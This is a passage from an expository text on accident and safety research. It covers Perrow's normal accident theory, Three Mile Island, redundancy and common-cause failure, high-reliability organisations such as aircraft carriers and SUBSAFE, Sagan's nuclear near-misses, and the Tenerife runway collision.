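There is less evidence for the other mechanisms. Flying a crew after two flights with thruster trouble looks like normalization of deviance, but engineers may instead have wrongly believed they had fixed the fault. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence of what the engineers thought at the time, which Vaughan found in archives for Challenger. The investigators also knew the history of both shuttle accidents, so they may have been quick to see a familiar pattern.

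NASA handled the aftermath more cautiously than it had handled the O-rings. It classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, even though nobody was hurt. However, the classification took about 20 months. Isaacman said that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown, and that no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected it. In 1985, NASA had continued to launch crews while a task force worked on the seals. Keeping crews off Starliner was also an easier decision, because NASA could send its astronauts up with SpaceX instead.

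## Are accidents inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are prone to a type of accident that can happen even if nobody does anything seriously wrong. He thought society may have to give up a technology if one such accident could kill hundreds of people. He did not count the loss of Challenger as an example of his theory, because NASA could have avoided it.

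### What makes an accident normal

Perrow called an accident "normal" if it follows from the way the system works, however rarely it happens. As he wrote in the later edition of *Normal Accidents*, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" (Perrow, 1999). He also called this a *system accident*, in which several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and the operators cannot understand in time. In a *component-failure accident*, by contrast, parts fail in a sequence that people had anticipated. A dam collapse is an example, because people understand what is happening even though they may be unable to stop the flood.

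System accidents are a small minority of accidents. American nuclear plants filed about 3,000 reports of safety problems a year. Perrow estimated that about 10% of these described accidents and that 5% to 10% of those accidents were system accidents, according to Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for students at Ohio University. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, almost all of them harmless to the public.

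Perrow traced system accidents to two properties. The first is *interactive complexity*. Interactions are *linear* if they follow the expected order of production or are at least easy to see, and *complex* if they are unplanned, unfamiliar or hidden. They tend to be complex where unrelated equipment stands close together, where one component serves two subsystems, or where operators have to infer the system's state from indirect readings. A system with a huge number of parts can still have mostly linear interactions, as a factory that builds fighter planes does.

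The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how a hidden interaction can arise between parts that were not designed to be connected but are close together. The ship scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil leaked into the pump room, thinned in the heat and seeped past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew then turned hoses on the fire, and the water spread the oil.

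The other property is *tight coupling*, meaning there is little slack between steps. A tightly coupled process cannot be paused, its steps have to happen in a fixed order, and only one method will produce the result. Its designers have to provide every backup in advance because operators have little chance to improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can take it next year.

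Perrow put the two properties on a chart, using his own judgement rather than measurements to place each system.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, railways, marine transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, mines, research firms, welfare agencies |

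He expected system accidents mainly in the top right quarter.

### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of a paper that Perrow wrote for the commission on the Three Mile Island accident. In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, one loop of water carries heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boils water in a second loop to drive the turbine. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines that controlled some valves. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but the fuel kept producing heat, as it does for days after a shutdown.

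Three emergency pumps started. An operator saw them running, but the valves on both of their pipes were closed, so no water reached the steam generators. Most likely, workers had closed the valves for a test two days earlier and forgotten to reopen them. A maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have revealed the problem, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. They found the closed valves after eight minutes. By itself, the delay had little effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

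Meanwhile, pressure in the reactor had risen and a relief valve had opened, as it should. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the reactor kept losing cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed. As the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island explained, the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close, not whether the valve had closed.

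No gauge showed the depth of water over the core. The operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that normally holds both water and steam. Steam bubbles forming in the reactor pushed water into the pressuriser, so the tank's level rose while the core was running short of water. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure and damage the pipes. Less than five minutes into the accident, they cut back the emergency pumps that were refilling the reactor.

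Other readings pointed to a leak, but each had an innocent explanation. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, for example, but it was usually hot because the valve had been leaking for weeks. Someone closed a backup valve after two hours and 22 minutes. By then the reactor had lost more than a third of its cooling water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but said "operator error" did not explain the fundamental causes. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), went further, arguing that the operators' decision was reasonable because they had to make it before anyone could know it was wrong. Experts at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, had shared the operators' fear of overfilling the system. After a similar incident at Davis-Besse in 1977,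 some of the company's engineers wanted to tell every plant to keep the pumps on, but their memo went around the company for more than a year without a decision. The company sent out the instruction after Three Mile Island, but within months it proved dangerous at another plant, and experts revised it to be closer to the old one.

### Who should be in charge?

The reversed instruction illustrates a wider problem Perrow saw in such plants. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to debate, operators must carry out a prepared response exactly, and only people at the top can see the whole system. But when a system is also complex, the people nearest to a strange combination of failures need discretion, because they are most likely to understand it and no manual covers it. A dam can have central control and a university can leave decisions to its departments, but a nuclear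 plant needs central control and local discretion at once. Perrow did not think any organisation could manage this, though researchers on high-reliability organisations later replied that some do.

In making his proposals, Perrow considered how much harm a technology could do, through accidents of either type, and how much it would cost to replace. He would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought their potential for catastrophe was great and their alternatives were affordable. He would have restricted some marine transport and research on recombinant DNA. He would have tolerated chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road traffic, and tried to improve them.

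The Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands, happened in December of the year the book appeared. Perrow had put chemical plants in the group he treated most leniently. He later pointed out that hundreds of plants could have caused a similar disaster over several decades, but only one had. A catastrophe also requires the wrong wind, many people nearby and no warning. This is a good reason to think catastrophes are rare, but it applies to nuclear plants too.

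His more modest suggestions have held up better. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he recommended making dangerous plants smaller, moving them away from cities and separating hazards that did not need to be together. His example was pools of spent nuclear fuel on top of reactors, which could become dangerous if the power failed. Ten years later, such a pool caused alarm at Fukushima.

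### How much does the theory explain?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the safety researcher Hopkins objected that the theory covers very few accidents, defines its terms badly and is of little use to policymakers. Perrow conceded much of the first point. He reviewed Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and concluded that none was a system accident. In each case, designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes, and a regulator who wanted to save lives would do better to start with those.

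Critics are also right that the theory is vague. *Accidents, Normal* opens by listing marine transport among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but its chart puts marine transport on the linear side. If Perrow could not place it consistently, other people are unlikely to agree on where to place less familiar systems.

Even Three Mile Island is a doubtful example of an inevitable accident. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described how such an accident could develop, including the misleading pressuriser level and the operators' mistaken response. The NRC received his report in November 1977, and Babcock and Wilcox the following April. Perrow replied that warnings stand out only in hindsight, since the NRC had thousands of other reports to read. That is a reasonable defence of the people who missed the warning, but the engineer had still foreseen this kind of accident, and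 a light showing the valve's real position might have prevented it. Hopkins later argued that ordinary management failures were enough to explain the accident. Perrow's account of what the operators faced is still convincing, but his claim that the accident could not have been prevented is much weaker.

Another difficulty is that an accident can be inevitable but very rare. Suppose each of 400 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The world should then expect an accident about once every 25 years, and over a long enough period one is almost certain. If the chance were one in a million, an accident would still be almost certain eventually, but the average wait would be 2,500 years. Anyone deciding whether to abandon a technology needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and the theory does not provide a rate.

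Aviation shows how much accident rates can change. Perrow put aircraft in the most dangerous quadrant of his chart, but by 2001 he accepted that travelling by airliner was safer than being at home. He explained that engineers had made aviation simpler and less tightly coupled, for example by replacing piston engines with jets and keeping aircraft further apart. He may have been right, but if a system's position on the chart can change, researchers have to measure it before they look at the system's accident record. Otherwise they can explain any good record by saying the system must have become simpler.

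Frederick Wolf tried to make such measurements. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) turned Perrow's concepts into quantities that could be compared between plants. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf studied 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to each refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances (p = 0.01). He suggested that managers can tighten coupling by cutting budgets, which removes slack that the process itself would allow.

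The title overstates this result. A refinery with little money may leak more just because it neglects maintenance, which a theory of cost pressure and drift would also predict. A release from one corroded pipe is a component failure, so counting releases does not measure system accidents. The study covered only refineries, so it could not show whether complex systems fail more often than linear ones. The result is some evidence that slack matters, but it barely tests Perrow's claim about mysterious interactions.

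### Why a second safeguard may add little

Engineers usually respond to the risk of failure with *redundancy*, the provision of more than one part to do the same job. Suppose a reactor has two channels that can each shut it down, and each fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, which is the assumption Leveson criticised in the Swiss cheese model, both channels fail once in 10,000 demands. But suppose a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a badly written maintenance procedure. The chance that both fail is then:

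- Shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Separate causes: 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00008
- Total: about 0.0011, or roughly one in 1,000

The pair is about ten times as likely to fail as the simple calculation suggests. A third channel would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too, because the probability of failure could not fall below 0.001. Reducing the shared fraction from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, cutting the probability of failure to about one in 5,000 with only two channels.

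Fukushima is the best-known example of such a common-cause failure. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed left only one of its 13 emergency generators usable. The loss of the generators was fairly easy to explain, because they depended on equipment that one wave could flood. Perrow (2011) nevertheless presented the disaster as an unpredictable cascade of the kind his theory describes.

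A shared cause can also be much less visible than a wave. Engineers had hoped that programs written separately would fail independently, so that a majority vote among them would hide almost every error. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, which decided from simplified radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

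Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. Some students had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused their programs to fail on the same difficult inputs.

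The results still gave some support to using several versions. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while at least two programs in a group of three failed on about 37. Voting would therefore have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, compared with more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. The programmers were students and the task was small, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial software, but the experiment shows that using separate teams does not guarantee independent failures.

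### Safeguards that cause accidents

An added safeguard can also fail in a way that starts an accident. The Fermi reactor near Detroit used liquid sodium as coolant. Its builders added pieces of zirconium sheet at the insistence of a safety committee, but the pieces did not appear on the blueprints. In October 1966 the flowing sodium tore one loose and carried it to where it blocked the coolant. Part of the core overheated, damaging four fuel assemblies.

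Perrow classed this as a component-failure accident, so it does not confirm his theory of system accidents. It does support his narrower argument that precautions can create new ways to fail. *Normal Accidents* also illustrates this argument with Chernobyl, where the test that went wrong was of a new safety system. Extra safeguards can also act when they should not. On one of NASA's Ranger missions to the Moon, a short circuit in a testing device drained the spacecraft's power before it arrived.

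In *Learning from Normal Accidents* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with American nuclear weapons, described three ways redundancy can backfire. Redundancy makes the system more complex, it can lead people to leave the work to one another, and it can encourage managers to run the system harder.

Adding guards at a nuclear site shows how complexity can increase a risk. More guards make an outside attack harder, but any guard might be a thief. If each guard has a one in 1,000 chance of being a thief, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one.

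A double check can lose most of its benefit when each inspector relies on the other. One inspector who finds 90% of faults misses ten in 100. Two such inspectors working independently would miss only one. But if each relies on the other and finds only 70%, together they miss nine.

The third effect resembles drivers taking more risks when they have better brakes, except that here the organisation takes the extra risk. At NASA, the second O-ring gave managers a reason to keep flying when the first was damaged. None of these effects necessarily outweighs the benefit of an extra safeguard. Sagan identified ways redundancy can fail, but did not show how often it does more harm than good.

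### When redundancy works

Redundancy is most useful when the backups differ from one another and do not depend on the same power supply, location or information. In June 1980, screens at American military command posts indicated that Soviet missiles were on their way. A faulty 46-cent chip had changed a zero to a two in a routine test message. Officers recognised a false alarm because neither the satellites nor the radars had detected a launch. The false message could not affect those sensors, as it could have affected a second screen fed by the same chip.

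People also have to notice when a backup breaks. At the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York in 1980, one of two drainage pumps had a blown fuse and the other had a stuck float. For several days, staff assumed that a high-water warning light was faulty, and about 100,000 gallons of water collected around the reactor vessel. The pumps failed for different reasons, so making their designs more different would not have solved the problem.

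Regular tests can catch such failures. Suppose a standby pump breaks once every ten years on average, and nobody finds out until the next test. If the plant tests it once a year, the pump will be out of order about 5% of the time, compared with about 0.4% if the plant tests it monthly. But testing also has risks, as the closed valves at Three Mile Island showed, so someone also needs to check that the equipment is back in service.

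Designers can also limit false alarms. Suppose each channel has a one in 100 chance of failing to act when needed, and the same chance of acting when it should not. If either of two channels can shut a plant down, needless shutdowns will be about twice as common as with one. If the plant has three channels and shuts down only when at least two agree, the chance of each type of error is about three in 10,000, provided the failures are independent.

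One safeguard, the containment building, did work at Three Mile Island. On the afternoon of the accident, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside it. The blast reached about half the pressure the building was designed to withstand, and the building held. Its builders had made it unusually strong because an airport was nearby. Unlike the emergency pumps, the building did not depend on the operators understanding what had gone wrong.

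## How do some organisations run dangerous technology with so few accidents?

Perrow doubted that any organisation could combine strict central control with discretion for the people closest to a problem. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to manage it. The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin had noticed that some operators of dangerous technology had far fewer serious failures than its complexity would suggest. They called these *high-reliability organisations*, or HROs. Perrow and Turner had worked mostly from accident records, but the Berkeley group wanted to see what such organisations did on an ordinary day.

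### The Berkeley fieldwork

The group started with the federal air traffic control system, the electricity grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and two Navy aircraft carriers, *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*. It later added PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, stresses that the researchers deliberately picked organisations they already believed met a near-perfect standard, and never meant to test a large sample to see which ones qualified. They did not count NASA as an HRO.

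La Porte was a former Marine Corps pilot, and Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* credits him with getting the team on board the carriers. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project opened with a one-day workshop on the *Carl Vinson*, where managers from all three organisations felt that they faced the same problems. Formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because the researchers did not yet know what to ask, so they relied on close case studies. They followed the two carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. One researcher tried to park model aircraft on the small replica deck that the crew used for planning, and jammed it so badly that on the real ship the crew would have had to push a plane overboard.

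The sites differed a good deal. Air traffic controllers keep a wide safety margin, with aircraft at least five miles apart, and they tend to stay in the job for years. An aircraft carrier works much closer to its limits, with a young crew that is always changing, so it is the hardest test of the theory.

### On the flight deck

In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report that much of a warship ran on formal orders, as they had expected, but flight operations did not. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had a duty to halt flight operations immediately if they saw a danger, without asking a superior. Officers did not punish sailors who turned out to be wrong, and often publicly congratulated those who were right.

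La Porte and Paula Consolini later described three ways of working, which Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises. In quiet periods, decisions follow rank. When the pace rises, a junior specialist may direct a senior officer. In an emergency, everyone carries out a rehearsed response. This was the group's answer to Perrow's dilemma. If an organisation can switch between central control and local discretion, it does not need both at the same moment.

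Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, however, that the sailor can only call a landing off. The plane then goes round again, which is nearly always safe because carriers usually sail where there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may cross the path of another plane taking off. It is easy to give junior people the power to stop when stopping is safe. The operators at Three Mile Island had no option that looked safe, since both leaving the emergency pumps on and turning them down seemed dangerous.

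The carriers also relied on overlapping checks. A landing plane catches a cable with its tail hook, and the crew has to set four braking engines below deck for the weight of each plane. The cable can tear the hook out if the setting is too heavy, and the plane can roll off the end of the deck if it is too light. Separate teams set the engines by hand in different compartments, so one team's slip cannot affect all four. But a wrong weight from the control tower could affect them all, which would be a common-cause failure. As many as a dozen people around the ship therefore listen to the same channel, and two stations repeat the settings aloud. Experienced listeners hardly follow the words, but they react almost instantly to anything that does not fit the routine.

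By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that cost a plane. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Experienced crew members thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in 20 years, from which Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one per million settings. At that rate, an average carrier would have a 37% chance of completing a million settings without a serious error. The Navy also kept no record of errors corrected in time, so nobody could count how often the checks had worked.

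The most surprising finding was the constant training. About half of an aircraft carrier's officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to do harm, and to some extent it did, because skilled people moved on as soon as they had mastered a job. But it also meant that nearly everyone was teaching one job while learning another. Newcomers questioned old routines, and the long-serving specialists, called chief petty officers, defended them. The researchers believed that this kept people from becoming complacent.

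When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks were "visibly higher". They suspected that another overloaded exercise contributed to the *Enterprise* running onto a rock off San Diego. These were observers' impressions rather than measurements, but they are the closest the study came to comparing a well-prepared crew with a less prepared one.

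Carrier crews also reward people for admitting errors. In a story that HRO researchers often retell, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted the planes in the air to land bases until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony. We can't tell from one story how often the Navy treats such admissions this well, particularly when the person making them has a career to lose.

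### Collective mindfulness

Karl Weick, a psychologist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, developed these observations into a general theory with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld in 1999. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* explains that they shifted the emphasis from how an organisation is structured to how its members think. In their theory, *collective mindfulness* is a shared habit of looking for small signs of trouble and acting on them before they grow. It has five principles, which Traficom's *Organizing for Reliable Work* describes as hard-won lessons in staying alert. Weick (2007) also names a corresponding lapse for each principle.

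| Principle | What people should do | Example on a carrier | Opposite lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a small error as a sign of a larger problem | Stop flying to look for a lost tool | Small failures go unnoticed |
| Reluctance to simplify | Look for views that complicate the first explanation | New officers and old chiefs argue over a routine | People accept a simple diagnosis |
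| Sensitivity to operations | Keep track of what is happening now | A dozen people monitor one channel | Managers take front-line work for granted |
| Commitment to resilience | Practise recovering from errors | Officers learn jobs that they may have to take over | People treat recovery as routine |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide | A specialist directs a superior at busy times | Experts defer to authority |

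(In the 1999 version, the last principle was "underspecification of structures", meaning that the organisation leaves open who will decide.)

An observer could look for all these behaviours before anything went wrong, which is an advantage over the Swiss cheese model. After an accident, though, overlooked small failures are as easy to find as latent conditions, and finding them proves just as little. The theory also gives little guidance on how much attention is enough. An aircraft carrier can stop flights in peacetime to look for one lost tool, but a manager who treated every irregularity that way would face the problem of false alarms and might never launch anything.

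### Certifying submarines

Much of the knowledge on a carrier is in people's heads, whereas the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, depends on written records. It began after the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board.

*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best reconstruction, though nobody knows exactly what happened. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the submarine's joints would have been substandard. At least one probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The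 crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months and gave it the narrow purpose of keeping the sea out and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. The Navy demands *objective quality evidence*, such as weld records, test results and signed forms, for everything that serves this purpose. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, however well the worker did it. SUBSAFE puts the burden of proof on the people who want to sail, whereas NASA had put it on the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger.

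The programme also divides authority among three independent offices. Programme managers manage cost and schedule, technical authorities set the standards, and a safety and quality office carries out audits. Only the technical authorities can approve an exception, so a manager who is running late cannot simply waive a requirement, the way NASA's booster project manager did flight after flight. Some audits check a single submarine's records and a sample of its equipment before it goes to sea. Others examine the practices of a whole shipyard or office, including the Navy's own headquarters. Staff must also attend yearly training in which they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, which may help preserve the memory of *Thresher* after the people who remember it are gone.

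Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not SUBSAFE-certified. Thresher Base, a submarine veterans' group, reported that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first 50 years. The Navy did scrap the *Miami* after a shipyard worker set fire to it in 2012, but SUBSAFE does not cover fire.

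This impressive record exaggerates what the programme changed, because losses had already become rarer by the time *Thresher* sank. After the Second World War the Navy lost the *Cochino* in 1949 and the *Stickleback* in 1958, so *Thresher* was the third in about 18 years. At that rate the Navy would have lost about eight more submarines in the next 50 years, but it lost one. Newer designs and better navigation may explain some of the difference. The one loss, *Scorpion*, is also poor evidence for certification. Sullivan says that SUBSAFE would not have prevented it, although the Navy's court of inquiry could not establish the cause.

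The programme also drifted for a time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that past success had made people complacent, and that they had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The independent safety office dates only from 1985, when the Navy was trying to correct this. SUBSAFE did not prevent drift, but its managers looked for it and found it before it led to the loss of a submarine.

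Copying such a programme takes time. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), NASA and the Navy formed a team in August 2002 to compare their safety practices. On 20 December the team issued its first report on SUBSAFE, four weeks before Columbia took off on its last flight.

### One director for the reactors

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, is responsible for the nuclear plants on American warships. Admiral Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* describes how it worked in 2003, when Bowman was its director. The law gives the director an eight-year term and posts in both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so one person answers for a reactor from its design to its disposal. Bowman interviewed every officer who applied to join. About 50 people reported to him directly, and staff who disagreed with a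 proposal put their case to him before he decided.

Bowman told Congress that safety at Naval Reactors was everyone's job rather than the task of a separate department. He did keep a small group of safety analysts, partly to check that the others were not "normalizing" threats. SUBSAFE puts much more emphasis on keeping safety separate. The two programmes also differ from the carriers, where officers leave after a few years. Senior managers at Naval Reactors had spent an average of more than 25 years in the programme. All three have good records, so none of these arrangements can be essential to a good record. Rickover warned against picking out a single factor, because each depended on the others. That may be true, but it makes his method hard to test, because if someone copies part of it and fails, a defender can always blame the part they left out.

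By 2003 US nuclear-powered warships had travelled 128 million miles without a reactor accident. This is weaker evidence that naval reactors were safer than civilian ones than the mileage suggests. The United States then had 103 naval reactors and 103 commercial ones, and its civilian plants had had two partial meltdowns, at Fermi and Three Mile Island. If the two fleets had been equally safe and had run for equally long, there would still have been a one in four chance of both accidents happening at civilian plants.

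### Sagan's nuclear near-accidents

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compared the Berkeley group's ideas with Perrow's by studying the American nuclear arsenal. Sagan found a long series of dangerous incidents in the records of the forces in charge of the weapons, even though the arsenal had seemed a favourable case for high-reliability theory. Those forces had money, discipline, many layers of backup and strong reasons to avoid mistakes.

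On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. Alarms went off at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm sounded, and pilots who believed that war had begun prepared to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

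In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there to watch over an early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, the Air Force would know whether the cause was an attack or a fault. The patrol was meant to prevent false alarms, but Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had crashed on the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders could have taken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack.

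Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better. He also argued that the discipline and loyalty the Berkeley researchers admired can prevent learning, because a close-knit unit may hide its mistakes and secrecy keeps others from finding them.

Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can take the same incidents as proof of either luck or strong defences. No nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, but even with a 2% chance of an accidental detonation each year, the United States would have had about a 38% chance of getting from 1945 to 1993 without one. The near misses would be more informative if someone could estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, as the NRC does for reactors. At Volk Field, for example, a pilot who had taken off would still have had to find a target and decide to fire.

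Bourrier credits Sagan with turning the two bodies of work into rivals. Sagan labelled the Berkeley group's theory optimistic and Perrow's pessimistic. In a 1994 special issue of the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, La Porte denied that the two were competing and described his research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow rejected this, and also suspected that the Berkeley researchers had grown too close to the people they studied.

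His suspicion has some basis, since the 1987 article on carriers appeared in a Navy journal and thanked the Navy as a "gracious host". But the same article criticised the shortened training and warned that naval officers are reluctant to admit they are not ready. Perrow and Sagan faced a bias of their own, because they relied on documents written mostly after something had gone wrong.

### Reliability or safety?

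Leveson and colleagues argued in 2009 that both sides had confused reliability, the probability that something does what its specification requires, with safety, the freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant that never misses a delivery but poisons its neighbours is reliable but unsafe, and a plant can be safe but unreliable if it never opens. The two can also conflict. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if it let only its best pilots land, and only in perfect weather, but it would then fail to prepare its crew for war.

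The criticism is fair when applied to the label "high reliability", which Rochlin also disliked. He thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better, because the original term suggests that an organisation has reached a fixed standard. The criticism is less fair to the fieldwork, since Rochlin and colleagues wrote that carrying fewer planes would make a carrier's deck safer, and that the Navy accepted the extra danger in exchange for more fighting power.

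Leveson and colleagues also argue that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are not tightly coupled, so the Berkeley cases don't contradict Perrow. Controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited connections between them, and they leave enough space between aircraft to correct a mistake. A carrier can usually delay its planes or send them elsewhere. This is convincing for planes in the air but less so for a crowded carrier deck, where a fire can spread from one parked plane to the next. In 1967 a rocket went off by accident on the carrier *Forrestal*, and the fire reached bombs on the planes, killing 134 men. A similar fire killed 28 on the *Enterprise* in 1969.

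### Could any record settle the argument?

The 1969 fire also shows that an organisation's apparent reliability depends on which years an observer studies. The *Enterprise* looked like a model of reliability to researchers who boarded it in the 1980s, but it would have looked very different in 1970. Flight Safety Australia reports that American naval aircraft losses fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015. The Navy also changed its aircraft, decks and landing systems over that period, so the totals do not show how much of the improvement came from the way crews worked.

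A fair test of the theory would need a rule for deciding which organisations are HROs. Rochlin proposed six criteria in 1993, which Roberts reproduces. Several concern what society expects, for example that the organisation must stay reliable to be allowed to keep operating and that outsiders will quickly notice any decline. An organisation could meet these and still have a terrible accident. If the rule is instead a good safety record, an organisation stops being an HRO when it has an accident, so no accident can count against the theory.

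Later accidents make this objection more serious. A PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people, and in 2018 a worn hook on one of the company's power lines broke and started a fire that killed 85. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter, both in contact with the same control tower, collided near Washington, killing 67. The Berkeley researchers could reply that they studied only parts of these organisations, as Roberts says. They watched people running the grid and the reactor, and did not inspect pipelines or hooks. This defence is reasonable, but it means their findings describe good teams more than reliable organisations.

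The greater weakness is that the researchers looked only at organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether worse ones lacked the same habits. Many armies also train constantly, and their soldiers check one another's work. Without a comparison, nobody knows which practices on a carrier prevent accidents and which are merely naval custom.

The sites were also unusual in ways that would make safety easier. According to La Porte and Consolini, the people there knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, and the technology had been fairly stable. Leveson and colleagues add that air traffic control had changed little in 30 years, and that no other goal seriously competed with safety in the organisations the group studied, including carriers in peacetime. Leveson and colleagues overstate this last point, since the Navy cut one ship's training to save money while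 the group was studying that ship. But Bowman said that Naval Reactors asked for more time or money when it needed it, which few companies could do.

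## How do people cope with surprise, and should safety be studied through success?

The Berkeley researchers watched experienced crews doing work they understood. Weick was also interested in people who suddenly find that they do not understand what is happening. He used the word *sensemaking* for how people form a clear enough picture of a situation to act on it. Sensemaking comes before decision-making, since a pilot who wrongly believes the runway is empty sees no decision to make. Researchers in resilience engineering later asked what helps people and organisations cope with such surprises. One of them, Hollnagel, concluded that safety staff should spend more time studying work that goes well.

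### Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, a bomb at Las Palmas airport in the Canary Islands forced many flights to divert to the nearby island of Tenerife. They included two Boeing 747s, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan American. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* describes what followed.

Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so both 747s had to taxi along the runway. The KLM plane reached the far end and turned round to take off while the Pan American crew were still looking for their exit. Visibility had dropped to about 300 metres, and the controllers could see neither plane. The KLM captain was also short of time. Under new Dutch rules he could be prosecuted if his crew exceeded their working hours, and the rules were so complicated that he could not work out the limit in the cockpit.

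The copilot pointed out that they did not have clearance, and the captain told him to ask for it. The controller gave them a route to fly after departure, which was not permission to take off. While the copilot was still reading the route back, the captain released the brakes. The copilot ended with "we're now at takeoff". The controller seems to have thought the plane was waiting in position, and he said "Okay" before telling the KLM crew to stand by. At that moment the Pan American crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two messages overlapped and caused a shrill noise in the KLM cockpit.

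The KLM flight engineer heard a later exchange and asked whether the other plane was clear. The captain answered emphatically that it was, and nobody objected again. The planes collided about 13 seconds later, 36 seconds after the captain had released the brakes. The collision killed 583 people and is still the deadliest accident in aviation history.

Spanish investigators concluded that the fundamental cause was the captain's decision to take off without clearance and his failure to stop. Weick thought this was too narrow. In his view, as Psych Safety's *The Vulnerable System* summarises it, the bomb and the fog had interrupted everyone's routines, and stress then narrowed their attention and pushed them back towards their strongest habits. The captain had spent years training pilots in a simulator, where they take off without waiting for a controller's clearance. Stress also made it harder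 for the junior crew to contradict him, so the crew adopted his view of what was happening on the runway.

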